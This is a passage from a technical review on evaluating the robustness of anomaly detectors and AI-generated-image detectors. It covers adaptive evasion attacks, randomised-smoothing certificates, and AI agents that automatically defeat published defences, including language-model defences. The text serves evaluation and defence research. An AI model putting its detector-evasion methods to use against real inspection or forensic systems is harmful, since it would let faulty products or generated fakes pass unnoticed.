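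- The attack must target the complete system, including any step that shifts, blurs or purifies the input. An attack on the undefended network shows only whether the defence stops attackers who don't know about it.
- The attack's objective must match what the attacker wants. FrameShield's comparison shows how much a poorly chosen objective can hide.
- A failed search is not evidence of robustness if the defence has merely deprived the search of useful gradients. The evaluator has to work around random or non-differentiable steps.
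- Attacks should get stronger when they have more steps, a larger radius or more information. If they don't, the search is probably failing.
- The evaluator should design an attack for each defence, try several, and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) show how much the first principle matters. Their detector needs only a few photographs of a normal product, four in the main tests. It compares each patch of a new image with the most similar patch in those photographs, using features from a large network that they don't retrain. To defend the detector, they take the median score of eight slightly shifted copies of the image and add a small network that moves altered features back towards normal ones.

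On MVTec-AD, the defended detector had an AUROC of 97.7% on unaltered images. At a radius of 8/255, an attack designed for the undefended detector lowered this to 76.2%, and an adaptive attack, designed for the defended one, lowered it to 67.1%. The defence still helped, since the undefended detector's AUROC under attack was 25.8%. Knowing about the defence helped the attacker about as much as doubling the radius, because the non-adaptive attack lowered the AUROC to 67.0% at 16/255.

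It also affects the comparison with PatchGuard, which scored 68.3% in Khan and Krawczyk's tests. They count their own detector's 76.2% as the better result. But PatchGuard is a single trained network, so an ordinary attack on its score already targets the complete detector. The comparable figure for their detector is 67.1%, slightly worse than PatchGuard's.

Some of their results fail the fourth check. On VisA, another inspection benchmark, the adaptive attack left the detector at 62.5% and the non-adaptive attack left it at 61.8%. An attacker who knows more can always use the less informed attack, so the adaptive search must have missed a stronger attack. On a third benchmark, a single-step attack reduced the detector's ability to locate defects slightly more than the 20-step non-adaptive attack did. Khan and Krawczyk take the smooth decline in performance as the attack radius grows from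 0 to 16/255 as a sign of genuine robustness. A more demanding check would keep raising the radius. At about half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so an attack that still left an AUROC above 50% must be faulty.

Stoica and colleagues report a similar result. Their main tests attack the score underneath their defence. In a small test, an attack aimed directly at the defended score was weaker by about 3 points of AUROC. They argue that the underlying score gives the attacker more precise information. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out a better attack on the complete detector.

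### Detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images often pass an image through all or part of a diffusion model and measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original. The error tends to be smaller for generated images than for photographs. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested three such detectors, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, on four image generators. Each test set had 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. Accuracy was high on unaltered images but fell to nearly 0% when an attacker who knew the detector changed each pixel by up to 8/255.

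An attacker who knew neither the target's method nor the generator behind its training images could prepare the changes on a different detector. The target's accuracy then averaged about 50%, because it gave every image the same label. If that label is "real", the target misses every generated image despite its 50% accuracy.

Adversarial training barely improved DIRE's accuracy under attack, which stayed between 0% and 3.4%, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images to between 64% and 86%. LaRE² reached 23% to 39% accuracy under attack for three generators and 90% for the fourth, FLUX. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how weak each detector's evidence is. The attack changed DIRE's reconstruction errors by about 90% of their size, which left the network little to learn from. LaRE²'s features changed less, and least for FLUX.

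Purifying the images with a diffusion model mostly left accuracy near 50%. Jiang and colleagues explain that purification works much like the detectors' own reconstruction step, and the attacker has already optimised the changes to survive that step. Purification also lowered accuracy on unaltered images to between 51% and 63%, because it removes the traces that distinguish generated images from real ones.

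### What smoothing can prove

A certificate, unlike a test result, holds against every attack within its radius. Randomised smoothing, which *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes as a leading approach, can provide one for almost any classifier. A detector that flags or accepts is a classifier with two labels. The operator adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the detector on each, and goes with the majority. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the majority verdict, no change with a straight-line length below

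$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original input and those of the altered one. A change of length s can lower the share p no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than R. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, R is about 0.23. The certificate guarantees that no change shorter than R lets an evader get a flagged anomaly accepted or a saboteur get an accepted normal input flagged.

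This radius is small compared with those in the tests above. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the straight-line length of the change is 1.74. A certificate of 0.23 covers a change of only about 1/255 to every value. The operator must also estimate p from a sample. If all of 25 noisy copies get the same verdict, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 76%, which gives a radius of 0.07. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius is still only 0.32. Certifying 1.74 with that many copies would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.54, more than half the brightness range.

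Stoica and colleagues' experiments show how much noise can cost. Their detector, ROSS, takes the median score of 25 noisy copies and gives a bonus to inputs that look normal and whose scores vary little. These are its AUROCs in per cent on CIFAR-10 for one underlying score, when the attacker alters only the anomalies:

| Noise level | No attack | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
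| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 50.5 |

ROSS has no certificate, so its figures under attack are upper bounds, like the others. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had proved in 2020 that a median score can be certified. If an alteration has length s and the noise level is σ, the altered input's median score can't exceed the Φ(s/σ) quantile of the scores of noisy copies of the original. When s equals σ, this limit is the 84th percentile. But for a length of 1.74 and noise of 0.1, it is practically the 100th, so the certificate excludes almost nothing.

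Networks trained on noisy images handle added noise better. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training, and ROSS uses ready-made networks. Training with noise might therefore reduce the loss of clean performance, but the operator could no longer simply add the defence to an existing network.

Certificates are easier to obtain when an input has fewer values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the traffic features that an attacker controls directly, and its guarantee covers only changes to those features. It is meant to stop attacks that change each feature by up to 0.05, a total Euclidean distance of about 0.19 to 0.26. The main certified radii are 0.05 and 0.15, so the certificates don't fully cover these attacks, but the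 gap between certified radius and attack size is far smaller than for images.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Designing an attack for every defence takes expert time, and AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent receives a paper and its code and has to defeat the defence. It includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. In March 2025 the best single agents defeated 75% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. In the version published at a conference later that year, a combination of agents defeated 87% and 37%.

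Those agents used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much more capable, so 37% is almost certainly too low now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, with no human involved. *Claudini* proposes such automated research as a minimum standard for testing defences.

Adaptive evaluation is partly automated, so designers have little excuse for skipping it. But an agent's failure to defeat a detector is weak evidence that the detector is robust, because the agent may have missed an attack that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts routinely defeated language-model defences that had withstood automated attacks.

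Automated testing also needs code that runs. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code but got the code from only 46 to work. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

### Why a result holds for one attack set

In the ROSS experiments, noise levels of 0.025 and 0.1 give almost the same AUROC at a radius of 2/255, but their AUROCs differ by 35 percentage points at 8/255. An operator who tested them only at 2/255 would miss this difference. Khan and Krawczyk list a rival detector, COBRA, at 75.1% on MVTec-AD, but they tested it at 2/255, so that figure doesn't show whether COBRA would beat PatchGuard's 68.3% at 8/255.

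A guarantee for a large attack set covers every set inside it, but the usual sets often don't contain one another. An attacker limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by half the brightness range, far more than a limit of 8/255 per value allows. An attacker under the per-value limit can change every value by 8/255, which adds up to a straight-line distance of 1.74 and exceeds the 0.5 limit. Robustness under one limit therefore doesn't imply robustness under the other.

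Both sets may fail to describe the real opponent. A supplier who wants to get faulty parts past an inspection camera is more likely to polish or paint them than to edit the camera's images. Khan and Krawczyk leave such physical changes to future work.

All of these tests also start from the anomalies in a benchmark and let the attacker alter each one slightly. A real evader can choose the starting point too, and would choose the type of defect or intrusion that the detector recognises least well. An average over a benchmark's anomalies still assumes a fixed distribution of them, even if the attack on each one is adaptive. Reporting the worst category as well as the average would better show what such an evader could achieve.

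### What a detector's report should state

A report on a detector's robustness should define the attack set, including the distance measure, the radius and the features the attacker can change. It should also state what the attacker knows, whether the attack targets the complete detector, and how much computation the attack used. It should give separate results for anomalies the attacker hides and false alarms the attacker causes, next to the results on unaltered inputs. If the detector has a certificate, the report should give the certified radius and the share of inputs covered, because a certified radius of 0.23 and a test in which no attack succeeded at radius 8/255 are different kinds of evidence. Releasing working code lets others look for attacks that lower the reported results.

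The report should also give detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold the operator could use. An AUROC doesn't determine either rate, and Tramèr could not audit detectors whose evaluations gave only an AUROC. In Stoica and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the most robust version of ROSS had an AUROC of 59% when an attacker altered anomalies by up to 8/255. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, it missed 82% of those anomalies.
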